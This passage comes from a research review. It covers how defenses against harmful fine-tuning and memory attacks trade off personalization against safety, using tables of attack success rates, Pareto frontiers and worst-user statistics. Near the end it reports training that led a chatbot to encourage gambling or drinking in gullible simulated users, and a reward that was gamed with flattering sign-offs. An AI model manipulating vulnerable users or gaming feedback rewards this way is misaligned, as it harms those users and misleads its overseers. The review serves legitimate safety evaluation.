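| GSM8k | Qwen-8B | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Science10k | Llama-1B | 26.1 / 9.4 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
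| Science10k | Llama-8B | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Science10k | Qwen-4B | 29.5 / 27.0 | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| Science10k | Qwen-8B | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |
| ARC | Llama-1B | 19.3 / 9.4 | 68.6 / 10.7 | 67.6 / 4.8 | 63.5 / 3.1 |
| ARC | Llama-8B | 76.4 / 5.1 | 85.6 / 6.5 | 85.6 / 5.2 | 82.8 / 1.8 |
| ARC | Qwen-4B | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 85.9 / 5.8 | 84.8 / 4.5 |
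| ARC | Qwen-8B | 86.4 / 6.8 | 91.0 / 35.8 | 91.8 / 18.6 | 91.5 / 18.3 |
| BoolQ | Llama-1B | 42.1 / 9.4 | 87.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 17.1 | 85.3 / 12.8 |
| BoolQ | Llama-8B | 72.0 / 5.1 | 90.8 / 7.8 | 90.7 / 10.0 | 90.4 / 7.1 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-4B | 87.2 / 27.0 | 90.1 / 5.2 | 89.9 / 5.2 | 88.0 / 4.5 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-8B | 87.3 / 6.8 | 91.3 / 7.1 | 90.9 / 8.2 | 90.3 / 6.5 |

With the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint, accuracy fell in 11 of the 16 cases, rose in four and stayed the same in one. The average loss was half a point, but results varied widely. On Science10k, a set of science questions with written reasoning, Llama-1B lost 8.0 points, more than a quarter of what it had gained from fine-tuning. On GSM8k, Qwen-4B became more accurate and safer. For Qwen-8B on Science10k, SafeLoRA reduced both accuracy and safety, and even its safest checkpoint gave more harmful responses than plain LoRA.

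On Science10k and BoolQ, Llama-8B's most accurate checkpoints were both less accurate and more harmful than plain LoRA's. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' summary of the Llama results, that safety improved while accuracy fell, therefore doesn't hold for every row.

The two very high harm rates for Qwen models on ARC come partly from one-letter replies that the judge could not score reliably. On ARC and BoolQ, SafeLoRA restored some of the coherence that the Llama models' answers to other prompts had lost. It can therefore lower performance on the fine-tuned task while reducing the general degradation that fine-tuning causes.

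### Filtering the training data

A filter leaves the model and the training method alone and removes examples. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, score each example by the effect that training on it would have on refusals. They take one harmful test prompt and define

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Refusals often begin with "I" (as in "I cannot help"), and compliant answers with "Sure", so a higher S means a safer model. The score of a training example x is

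score(x) = g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the training loss on that example and g is the optimizer's adjustment of it. Training moves the weights against g, so a positive score means that learning from x lowers S.

GradShield works in these steps:

1. The provider fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests its safety. If the model passes, nothing else happens.
2. If it fails, GradShield scores every example using the original model.
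3. It fits one or two bell curves to the scores. With two curves, the cutoff separates the groups. With one, the cutoff is two standard deviations above the mean.
4. The provider fine-tunes the original model again without the examples above the cutoff. If the result is still unsafe or has lost too much accuracy, GradShield moves the cutoff and tries again.

A harmless dataset that passes the first test therefore loses no examples. If harmless data fails the test, as lists of facts might, the filter has to remove legitimate examples. Under the one-curve rule, it would remove about 23 of every 1,000 examples with normally distributed scores, whether or not any were harmful.

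The experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 task examples mixed with 100 harmful ones. The summarization score measures word overlap (ROUGE) with a reference summary, and the other task scores are accuracies. All task scores, and the attack success rates in the last two columns, are percentages.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | No defense | GradShield | ASR, no defense | ASR, GradShield |
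|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing chats | 34 | 53 | 53 | 98 | 1 |
| AGNews | 75 | 92 | 91 | 99 | 5 |
| GSM8K | 86 | 83 | 87 | 97 | 0 |
| ARC, easy | 87 | 97 | 94 | 96 | 4 |
| ARC, challenge | 74 | 81 | 79 | 99 | 5 |

The safety effect is clear, but the loss in task performance is too small to measure with this design, because each score comes from 100 test cases and a 3-point loss is three more wrong answers. Hu and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into every run, so the table has no result for an ordinary user with clean data.

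Defenses also require extra computation and data, as *Safety at One Shot* (2026) points out. GradShield's scoring takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning, and the second round of training takes additional time. SaLoRA needs about seven minutes of preparation for three hours of training, which is little for one customer but adds up if every user has an adapter. It also doubles the storage per adapter.

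### The same defense on other tasks and models

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, compared seven defenses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lisa and STAR-DSS act during training, and BDS weights the training examples. Antidote, Panacea, One-shot FT and the researchers' own method, SLDR, repair the model after training. The first two columns of numbers come from runs on clean data, and the last three from runs on data with 10 percent harmful examples. SST2 tests whether the model can classify film reviews as positive or negative. All figures are in percent.

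| Method | Harmful responses, clean data | SST2, clean data | AGNews | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.6 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 74.8 |
| Lisa | 1.5 | 73.7 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 69.3 |
| Antidote | 1.5 | 84.9 | 71.5 | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Panacea | 1.2 | 87.8 | 78.7 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| STAR-DSS | 1.6 | 84.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
| BDS | 1.1 | 92.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 73.1 |
| One-shot FT | 3.4 | 90.8 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
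| SLDR | 0.1 | 92.1 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 74.5 |

Some of these defenses do far more harm than good when the user's data is clean. Lisa lowered accuracy by almost 19 points and prevented about one harmful response in a thousand. One-shot FT lowered accuracy slightly and doubled the rate of harmful responses.

The accuracy lost with Lisa varies across models and training settings, though, so a single figure means little unless those are also given. With 20 percent harmful data, Lisa lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the same film reviews by only 0.2 points in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, but Llama-3.1 lost 18.4 points in the SLDR study. With 10 percent harmful data in the SLDR study, Mistral lost 10.3 points and Qwen2.5 only 1.3.

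SLDR loses little task accuracy mostly because it applies its repair selectively. It trains a small safety adapter on two layers and switches it on only when a query's internal activations resemble those of known harmful prompts. In a run with more training data, leaving the adapter on for every query lowered accuracy on AGNews from 84.3 to 72.7 percent. News items are easy to tell apart from requests for bomb instructions, but routing may not work as well for questions about medication or knives.

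In the GSM8K column, five of the seven defenses unexpectedly did better than no defense. In the GradShield results, the same base model solved 86 percent of the problems before fine-tuning and 83 percent after it, so the training may have taught the model nothing and slightly damaged it. A defense that keeps the model close to its starting point would then raise the score by limiting the effect of the training.

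### From task costs to per-user fit

Large losses in general performance almost certainly affect individual users too, because a fault such as copying examples out of the prompt makes an assistant worse for everyone. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least a tenth, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least a tenth in 79 to 89 percent of cases.

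A study of personalization can miss this loss if it measures the gain from the hardened model. Suppose hardening lowers the base model's accuracy on Mara's choices from 58 to 50 percent, and personalization then raises it to 62. Without the defense, personalization raised accuracy from 58 to 70. The gain is 12 points in both cases, but the hardened model ends up 8 points less accurate.

Small losses in task performance are much weaker evidence, because in mathematics and classification the original model can often already produce the right answer, and fine-tuning partly teaches it how to present that answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 46 percent on GSM8k in tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues and 86 percent in the GradShield study. Vishnubhotla and colleagues acknowledge that differences in answer format may have lowered some of their scores.

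The original model contains nothing about Mara's tastes, so a defense that keeps the fine-tuned model close to it can erase what the model has learned about her, even though the same defense can be harmless or helpful in mathematics. In the role-play experiments, the defense ROSE restored nearly all refusals but kept less than half of the gain in role score.

Which users would lose most depends on what the defense blocks. SafeLoRA derives its safe region from the difference between a base model and its chat version, so the region probably reflects politeness, formatting and instruction-following as well as refusals. The projection might therefore leave an adapter for tidy, courteous answers almost intact but remove much of an adapter for curt, opinionated ones. This is a guess based on how the method works, and a test on film reviews can't confirm it or rule it out.

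Filtering raises a similar doubt because the benchmark tasks are so repetitive. In one GradShield experiment without any defense, Hu and colleagues cut the number of chat summaries in the training data from 900 to 100, and the summarization score fell only from 52 to 51. Removing a few dozen examples would therefore hardly have changed the score. In a personal history, by contrast, a single exchange may be the only sign that the user is a vegetarian or hates being called by her first name.

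The missing comparison would require few resources. Training Tan and colleagues' film-tag adapters with SaLoRA, or projecting them with SafeLoRA, would show how much of their 12.2-point gain remains.

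## Drawing the frontier between per-user fit and safety

A developer who tests several personalization methods can score each resulting model on per-user fit and safety, and the model with the best fit is rarely the safest. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. The models that no other tested model dominates form the Pareto frontier. A developer who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick a dominated model, but choosing among the models on the frontier depends on how much safety they would give up for a point of fit.

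### Seven role-play models

The role-play experiments by Zhao and colleagues provide a worked example. The table pairs the role score, a proxy for fit, with the refusal rate for direct harmful requests. All the trained models are fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B.

| Model | Role score | Refusal (%) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.50 | 95.06 | None |
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.62 | 72.97 | All five defenses |
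| SEAL | 26.91 | 73.83 | SafeInstr, SPPFT, SaRFT |
| Vaccine | 26.76 | 74.49 | SafeInstr, SPPFT, SaRFT |
| SafeInstr | 27.14 | 76.72 | None |
| SPPFT | 27.09 | 78.13 | None |
| SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.08 | None |

The frontier consists of the base model, SaRFT, SPPFT and SafeInstr. Moving from SafeInstr to SaRFT lowers the role score by 0.23 points and raises refusal by 10.36 points, or about 45 points of refusal per point of role score. Moving from SaRFT to the base model lowers the role score by 5.41 points and raises refusal by 7.98 points, or only about 1.5 per point. A developer who wants the model to play the character at all would therefore probably choose SaRFT.

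Zhao and colleagues call SaRFT's balance Pareto optimal, but this claim is weaker than it sounds because the untouched base model, which has learned nothing about the character, is Pareto optimal too. The label also depends on which models are compared. Including the decoding defense ROSE, which scores 23.67 and 94.48, adds a fifth undominated point. Plain fine-tuning with LoRA, without any defense, scores 27.62 and 83.32, which beats SPPFT and SafeInstr on both measures, so those two defenses are on the frontier only if the developer has already ruled out LoRA without a defense.

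Plain fine-tuning also changes position. SaRFT dominates it with full fine-tuning, but with LoRA, SaRFT is safer and has a lower role score (26.38 and 93.55), so both models are undominated.

### Hypervolume

Researchers often use hypervolume to summarize a whole frontier in one number. With two measures, this is the area that the frontier dominates, counted from a chosen reference point (P₀, S₀). If we list the undominated models from the highest fit to the lowest, so that safety rises down the list, the area is

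HV = Σᵢ (Pᵢ − P₀)(Sᵢ − Sᵢ₋₁)

With a reference point of (20, 70), the four undominated role-play models cover an area of 131.8. SafeInstr contributes 48.0, SPPFT adds 10.0, SaRFT adds 61.8 and the base model adds 12.0. Without SaRFT, the other three cover 83.4, so including it enlarges the area by 48.4, or 58 percent.

If the reference point is (0, 0) instead, SaRFT still enlarges the area by 48.4, but the other three models cover 2,484, so the improvement is only 2 percent. A percentage gain in hypervolume therefore means little without the reference point. The percentage also doesn't show where the gain occurred, which matters to a developer who would never accept a refusal rate below, say, 90 percent.

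### Tracing a curve with one setting

Each defense in the role-play table appears as a single point, but most defenses have a setting that makes them stronger or weaker. To trace a method's curve, researchers run it at several values of that setting and keep the user, the training data and the tests the same. Suppose two defenses for Mara's model give these results, with fit first and refusal second:

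| Setting | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 69 / 81 | 68 / 84 |
| Medium | 67 / 90 | 66 / 88 |
| Strong | 60 / 92 | 64 / 93 |

A developer who needs a refusal rate of at least 92 percent should choose B, which reaches that rate with 4 more points of fit than A. A paper that tested only the medium setting would instead report that A dominates B. With one point per method, we can't tell whether two curves cross, and a gap between two methods may only mean that their developers chose different strength settings.

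The penalty weight λ sets the strength of SaRFT, and λ = 0 turns it into plain fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues chose λ separately for each character and don't report a sweep. Their listed values run from 0 to 1, and four of the ten fully fine-tuned Llama characters use 0. The SaRFT point is therefore an average over several strengths, and nobody knows how much the role score would fall if a higher λ were used to recover the missing refusals.

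Sweeping steering strength takes less compute because it requires no retraining. However, *FleetPilot* (2026) warns that steering harder doesn't always produce a steadily stronger effect, since the rest of the model's computation isn't linear. A curve can therefore bend back on itself, and testing only the weakest and strongest settings would miss this. The paper also points out that a steering direction may capture something other than the user's preference.

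*AlphaSteer* (2025) reports such a sweep for a method that steers models toward refusal. It multiplies the model's activations by a learned matrix, built so that the result is close to zero for harmless prompts and large for malicious ones. As the steering strength increased, the method blocked more attacks while the model's general performance held steady. Competing methods lost performance as they became safer. A similar design might protect a user's preferences, but only if the steering also has little effect on prompts from that user's history, which general performance tests don't measure.

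The amount of stored information is another natural setting to vary. PS-Bench found that harmful answers increased as the number of retrieved memories rose from one to ten, but it didn't measure how well the answers suited the user at each step. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of personalized answers based on app records, gave models between zero and four relevant records about a user. Personalization scores rose with each added record, but the study didn't test safety at each step. The two sets of results can't be combined into one curve because the studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

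### Sweeps of a reward weight

No published experiment appears to vary the weight on safety relative to a reward fitted to individual users and then run a universal safety test, though two studies from 2025 and 2026 come close.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, researchers at Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, which scored helpfulness, safety and the probability that a user would react to an answer with a heart. They fixed the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. In live tests, users reacted with hearts 9.7 percent more often at a weight of 0.1 than at zero, and 28 percent more often at 0.3. Safety scores fell by a similar amount at both nonzero weights.

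The higher weight looks clearly better if only hearts and safety are considered, since it brings nearly three times the gain in hearts for about the same loss in safety. The researchers still preferred the lower weight because the higher one reduced helpfulness more. A plot of two measures can make an option look pointless even when a third measure justifies it.

The study also suggests why the two goals conflict. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, so the heart model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter such examples out of its training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. The gain isn't per-user fit, because hearts measure what pleases users on average and every user got the same model. Some of the gain came from tricks such as ending an answer with "Bye! Sending Love!"

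Hao and colleagues' study of film recommendations comes closer to individual users. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with safety weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. As the weight increased, violations of users' sensitivities fell steadily, while the share of suitable films in the top ten changed by less than 0.3 percent. But an earlier training stage had already achieved most of the reduction in violations, cutting them from 18.9 to 1.4 percent while raising the share of suitable films found from 6.8 to 10.6 percent. The three weights therefore cover only the last part of the trade-off curve. "Safety" here also means respecting the user's own limits, which is part of giving her what she wants. A weight on refusing dangerous requests could affect fit quite differently.

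Hao and colleagues also varied the risk level at which a film counts as unsafe, from 0.50 to 0.80, and used the same level for training and testing. The definition of a violation therefore changes from point to point, so the results don't form a single curve. To produce one, the researchers would have to train models at different levels but test them all at the same level.

### What a memory safeguard cost

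*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* measures how its safeguard affects both personalization and safety. The safeguard is a reminder to the assistant not to let memories justify a request. A language model flags retrieved memories that might do so, then writes the reminder. The memories stay in the prompt.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with three memory systems. F1 measures how closely the assistant's answers to questions about past conversations match reference answers. Without memories, the attack success rate was 23.1 percent.

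| Memory system | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.73 | 19.63 | 44.18 | 44.94 |
| MemU | 28.46 | 19.40 | 34.71 | 34.05 |
| A-Mem | 29.66 | 24.14 | 29.95 | 24.38 |

With MemOS, the attack success rate fell by 31.7 percent and F1 rose by 1.7 percent, so the defended model did better than the undefended one on both measures. With MemU, safety improved about as much, but F1 fell by 1.9 percent. With A-Mem, the attack success rate and F1 each fell by 18.6 percent.

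The loss for A-Mem is probably larger than that. The paper's appendix reports an F1 of 21.16 after the intervention, a fall of 29 percent. The 24.38 in the main results looks like a copying error, because it is exactly A-Mem's score on another measure, BLEU-1, before the intervention. MemOS made a small gain overall, but its F1 rose from 43.4 to 55.4 on questions about time and fell from 49.9 to 46.6 on questions that need only one piece of information.

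With MemOS and MemU, the defended assistant gave fewer harmful answers than the assistant without memories. The reminder's general instruction to refuse dangerous requests may explain this, but it could also make the assistant refuse harmless ones. An F1 score on questions about past conversations might not reveal these refusals, so the safeguard also needs tests for over-refusal and for whether the answers suit the user.

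The safety gain also depends on the test requests. On the requests reworded to suit each persona, the safeguard lowered A-Mem's average attack success rate from 35.4 to 15.5 percent, a drop of 56 percent. With either set of requests, each memory system has only two points, one with the safeguard and one without. The instructions for flagging memories are deliberately strict, covering anything that could plausibly weaken the assistant's caution. Looser instructions might reduce A-Mem's F1 less while keeping much of the protection, and testing a few versions would show whether they do.

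### One model or nineteen

A frontier can also compare different base models, as in LUNAR. The benchmark has 150 synthetic users, each with twelve weeks of app records about clothing, food, housing and travel, and 300 questions whose best answers depend on those records. GPT-5.1 rated the answers of 19 models from 1 to 5 for personalization and for privacy. An answer lost privacy points if it quoted exact times and places, brought up unrelated parts of the user's life or speculated about her personality.

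Four models are on the frontier. Gemini Flash has the highest personalization score (3.90), followed by Kimi-K2.6 (3.83), GPT-4.1-mini (3.11) and GPT-4o-mini (2.76). Their privacy scores are in the opposite order, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a clear trade-off between personalization and privacy.

The plot is useful for someone choosing which model to buy, but it doesn't show how much personalization a developer must give up to make a given model reveal less. GPT-4o-mini differs from Gemini Flash in its size, its training data and the company that trained it, and any of these could explain why it reveals less and personalizes less. Gemini Flash might keep almost all of its personalization if it were instructed to use the records without quoting them, but finding out would require testing it with and without those instructions.

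The opposite error is also possible. If newer models are better at both personalization and privacy, the 19 points could slope upward even though every model loses some privacy when its developer pushes it to personalize more.

Part of the slope may also come from the scoring, since an answer rates higher on personalization when it covers the relevant facts in the user's records but lower on privacy when it displays too many of them. Small differences on the plot deserve little weight, because the judge's privacy rankings agreed with those of human annotators 71.1 percent of the time and the significance tests compare each model with the midpoint of the scale, not with nearby models. Six models scored above the midpoint on both measures, which is some evidence against a strict conflict.

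LUNAR came close to producing a curve for each model. When Kimi-K2.6 received only the records relevant to the question instead of all of them, its personalization score rose from 3.83 to 4.07. Its privacy might also have improved, because it had less irrelevant material to reveal, but Zhang and colleagues rated privacy only for answers based on the full records.

### Reading the shape of a curve

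The shape of a method's curve for one model and one user shows how far personalization and safety conflict. Mara's base model scores 58 on fit and 94 on refusal, and her adapted model scores 70 and 76. If the two goals are compatible, some setting scores close to the best on both, perhaps 69 and 93. The curve then runs almost level from the base model to that setting and drops almost vertically to the adapted model. If the goals are opposed, the curve is a steep diagonal between the two models, and each point gained in fit lowers refusal by about 1.5 points.

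The diagonal is a useful standard because a developer can reach it without any defense. Sending a random three-quarters of Mara's requests to the adapted model and the rest to the base model would give an average fit of 67 and a refusal rate of 80.5 percent. Her defended model has the same fit and refuses 90 percent, so the defense raises the refusal rate by 9.5 percentage points over random routing.

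The role-play results with LoRA are much closer to the corner than to the diagonal. SaRFT kept 80 percent of the gain in role score and prevented 87 percent of the loss in refusals, whereas a random mixture that kept 80 percent of the gain would have prevented only 20 percent of the loss. This result covers one method on one base model, averaged over ten characters, and the shape of the frontier can vary with the data. Dong and colleagues found that the same method of fitting reward models to one user did not reduce safety on TL;DR but reduced it considerably on P-SOUPS.

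A frontier always slopes downward, because a model that is worse than another on both measures is not on it. The slope alone is therefore no evidence of conflict, and noise alone can produce an apparent trade-off. If six models are equally good and their scores on the two measures differ only by independent chance, an average of 2.45 of them will be undominated. In the role-play table, three of the six trained models are undominated, which is about what chance would give. The better evidence for SaRFT is its lead of almost 9 points in refusal over the next-best trained model. The 0.05-point difference in role score that keeps SafeInstr on the frontier could easily disappear in a second run.

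Noise can also make the frontier appear to have a square corner. If researchers try twenty settings and plot the best-looking one, they will tend to pick a setting that was lucky on both tests. They can avoid this by choosing the setting using half of the test items and plotting its scores on the other half.

The scale of the axes affects the picture just as much. The six trained role-play models differ by only about half a point in role score. If both axes run from 0 to 100, the models form a nearly vertical column, and refusals seem to vary with no loss of fit. If the role-score axis runs from 26.5 to 27.2, the step from SaRFT to SafeInstr becomes a long diagonal. Plotting failures on a logarithmic scale similarly makes the improvement from 90 to 99 percent refusal look as large as the one from 99 to 99.9 percent, although the first is ten times as large on a linear scale.

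Rescaling the axes doesn't change which models dominate which, because dominance depends only on the order of the scores. The frontier's shape is easier to judge if fit is scaled so that the base model scores 0 and the adapted model scores 1, and safety is scaled so that the adapted model scores 0 and the base model scores 1. A model with the adapted model's fit and the base model's safety is then at (1, 1), and the diagonal runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in every study. But this scale stretches even a half-point gain in fit across the whole width of the plot, so the original scores and their margins of error need to appear beside it.

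## Average users and worst-off users

Mara's curve describes one user. A company with many users has to judge the whole system, so it needs a way to summarize their scores. Its choice of summary can change which system looks safer.

Suppose researchers test two systems with 1,000 users each. System A gives harmful answers to 2 percent of the test requests for 980 users and to 40 percent for the other 20. System B gives harmful answers to 3 percent for every user. Suppose also that 100 of system A's users are over 65, including 15 of the 20 users with the 40 percent rate.

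| Summary | Question it answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How often do users get harmful answers on average? | 2.76% | 3% |
| Standard deviation | How unequal are the users' rates? | 5.3 points | 0 |
| Worst user | How bad does it get for anyone? | 40% | 3% |
| Worst age group | Does a known kind of user fare badly? | 7.7% | 3% |
| Mean of the worst 5% | How do the worst-off users fare? | 17.2% | 3% |
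| Share of users above 10% | How many users face an unacceptable rate? | 2% | 0% |

System A has the better mean, but B is better on every other row. Some rows depend on the researchers' choices. The mean of the worst 10 percent of A's users is only 9.6 percent, because it averages the 20 badly served users with 80 others. A threshold of 50 percent would show no problem. Researchers should therefore set these cutoffs before they see the results. The seven-point scale for likelihood of harm in *Safe for Whom?* offers one basis for a threshold, since a 5 means harm to the user is probable.

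Reports should give the mean alongside any measure of spread, because a system that gave every user harmful answers 40 percent of the time would have a standard deviation of zero. The personalization bias score has the same weakness.

For harm to other people, the mean is the better guide, because a bomb does the same damage whichever user got the instructions. By that measure system A is better, since it gives 8 percent fewer harmful answers. When the harm falls on the user, as with advice about debt or self-harm, it matters more whether the harmful answers are concentrated on a few users. Someone who gets bad advice two times in five may have little chance to recover from any of it.

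The mean over users also gives every user equal weight, however many requests they send. If A's 20 badly served users each send ten times as many requests as the other users, 8.4 percent of all requests get a harmful answer, and A is worse than B even on average.

Average and worst-case results often agree. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, using both the average risk score and the average for the worst 5 percent of prompts. The two measures rank the models almost identically. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet trade places, and the gap between them is small. *SHARP* nevertheless argues that averages hide large differences in worst-case behavior. Its worst cases are prompts, and every model answered the same ones. With personalization, each user in effect has a different model, so there is less reason to expect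 the average to predict results for the worst-off users.

### Luck in the worst score

The main objection to judging a system by its worst user is that the worst score is partly luck. Suppose the researchers send 50 requests per user to system B, where everyone's true rate is 3 percent. A user will get 1.5 harmful answers on average, but some will get more by chance. The probability of six or more is

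Pr(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ C(50, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5, ≈ 0.0037

Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 prompts, and every prompt has a 3 percent chance of an unsafe response. About four users will get six or more unsafe responses. The worst user will get six or seven about 87 percent of the time, an observed rate of 12 or 14 percent. All the users are equally safe, but readers might conclude from this rate that one of them faces four times the average risk. The worst score also tends to rise with the number of users. With 100 users, the most likely worst score is 10 percent, so worst-user figures from studies of different sizes aren't comparable.

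This objection doesn't hold for system A, because its 20 badly served users will each get about 20 harmful answers, far more than chance would produce if their true rate were 3 percent.

One remedy is to run more tests per user. With 500 requests each, the worst user's measured rate in system B will typically be just under 6 percent, but the researchers have to judge 500,000 answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to measure rare failures with fewer answers, called importance sampling. The researchers draw answers from a second model q, which they have steered to give harmful answers more often. They then correct for the steering by weighting each harmful answer y to a request x by π(y | x)/q(y | x), its probability under the model being tested divided by its probability under q. For a personalized system, they could in principle reuse the same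 answers for many users and recalculate the weights for each one.

Another remedy is to retest only the users who received many harmful answers. If the researchers flag everyone with six or more, they will flag about 4 users in system B and about 20 in system A. On 50 new requests each, the rate of harmful answers will fall back to around 3 percent for B's flagged users and stay near 40 percent for A's. This takes only about 1,000 extra answers for system A.

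Researchers can also pool information across users:

estimate_u = (h_u + k × m) / (n + k)

Here h_u is the number of harmful answers user u got in n tests, m is the mean rate for all users, and k sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward m. The data determine k, which is large if users differ no more than expected by chance. With k = 1,000, a user in system B with 7 harmful answers out of 50 gets an estimate of 3.5 percent instead of 14 percent. In system A, the true rates vary so much that k is only about 8.5, and a user with 20 harmful answers out of 50 gets an estimate of 35 percent.

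Pooling can hide a problem that affects very few people. If one user in 1,000 had a true rate of 40 percent and the rest had 3 percent, k would be about 214, and the estimate for that user would be only 10 percent. A retest would still reveal the problem.

One published result about users who are hard to fit may be due to chance. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta Reward Modeling, which uses the same kind of weighted sum as Shenfeld and colleagues' method. It learns starting weights that need only one training step on a new user's choices. During training, each user is weighted by σ((L_u − τ)/γ), where L_u is the user's prediction loss, τ is a cutoff and γ sets how gradually the weight changes around it, so poorly fitted users count for more.

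On PRISM, the method correctly predicted an average of 64.8 percent of choices for users it had trained on. The average was 37.9 percent for the worst-off tenth of these users, 43.4 percent for the worst-off fifth and 52.8 percent for the worst-off half. Without the extra weight for poorly fitted users, every figure was 0.3 or 0.4 points lower.

The low scores of the worst users are weak evidence that some users are harder to fit than others, though Cai and colleagues take them as a sign that reward models struggle with unusual preferences. The users had an average of six conversations each, and half of the data went to training. If this left ten test comparisons per user, and the model's true accuracy was 65 percent for every user, chance alone would give averages of 37, 44 and 53 percent for the worst-scoring tenth, fifth and half of users. These are almost exactly the observed figures.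 Some users may still be harder to fit.

### Users whom the majority outvotes

Simulated users, whose preferences the researchers know, provide better evidence of uneven gains. Dong and colleagues call someone a minority user if their choices match the majority's less than half the time. In Personal-LLM, the majority vote matches user 8's choices only 33 percent of the time, so this user would do better with the opposite of the majority's choice.

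A single reward model for everyone failed to capture user 8's preferences. A separate model trained only on this user's choices captured them, but a shared model with a user vector did so only partly. The shared model with a user vector had the best average accuracy, so a developer who chose by that measure would pick a method that serves user 8 less well than a separate model. User 8 is a reward model rather than a person, so this result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

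Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tried to help such users without making anyone else worse off. They simulated 100 users from Personal-LLM, with 20 comparisons each for training and 20 for testing. A user's support rate is the average share of other users who agree with her choices, and the 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's choices. Because most of the data comes from the majority, this model suits the majority best.
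2. Continue training a copy on the minority's choices alone.
3. Starting from the minority's model, train one final model on everybody's choices. For each training pair, it also learns to reproduce the preference probability given by the model for that user's group.

The table gives the percentage of test choices predicted correctly. In the second dataset, DSP, each of the 500 simulated users prefers one of five answer styles, and three of the styles have only 5 percent of the users each.

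| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| GPO, a personalized method | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| Personalized model from step 1 | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Step 1 with extra weight on the minority | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| Minority's model from step 2 | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
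| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Personalization doesn't always help the minority. On Personal-LLM, GPO was slightly more accurate than a single model for everyone for users in the majority, but 23 points less accurate for those in the minority. PAFO improved on the step 1 model for both groups in both datasets. It also weakened the link between accuracy and popularity. On Personal-LLM, a user with 10 points more support had about 7.7 points higher accuracy under the single model and 4.2 points higher under PAFO.

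The comparison with simple reweighting is less certain. The minority users made only 300 test choices on Personal-LLM, so PAFO's lead of 1.7 points amounts to five choices. The users are also less varied than they appear, because with the settings used, almost every simulated user follows just one of ten reward models. The 15 minority users may have only one or two distinct tastes among them.

Keeping two models would also have worked better than combining them. If the minority used the model from step 2 and the majority used the one from step 1, overall accuracy would be 88.9 percent on Personal-LLM and 79.0 on DSP, compared with 88.7 and 78.1 for PAFO. Zhao and colleagues object that a provider often won't know which group a user belongs to. The objection is fair for new users, but their model takes a user ID as input, so in these tests the provider already knows every user.

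Gains can also vary across demographic groups. In the toxicity experiments by Diaconescu and colleagues, prompt rewriting reduced error on average but increased it for mixed-race users. URIAL did well for white and mixed-race users, while classifier-guided token selection did well for Asian and Hispanic users. The study used only 200 prompts, so the results for smaller groups are uncertain. None of these studies of uneven gains tested whether the users who gained least also lost safety.

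### Harm aimed at a few

An average can hide severe harm to a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training can produce this pattern in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users, counting one sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs up and another sixteenth as a thumbs down.

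In the main experiment, users described problems such as gambling, drinking or violence to a chatbot therapist, which also received a short background on each user. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behavior. Their backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users appeared independent and didn't reward such encouragement. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the chatbot's answers were harmful.

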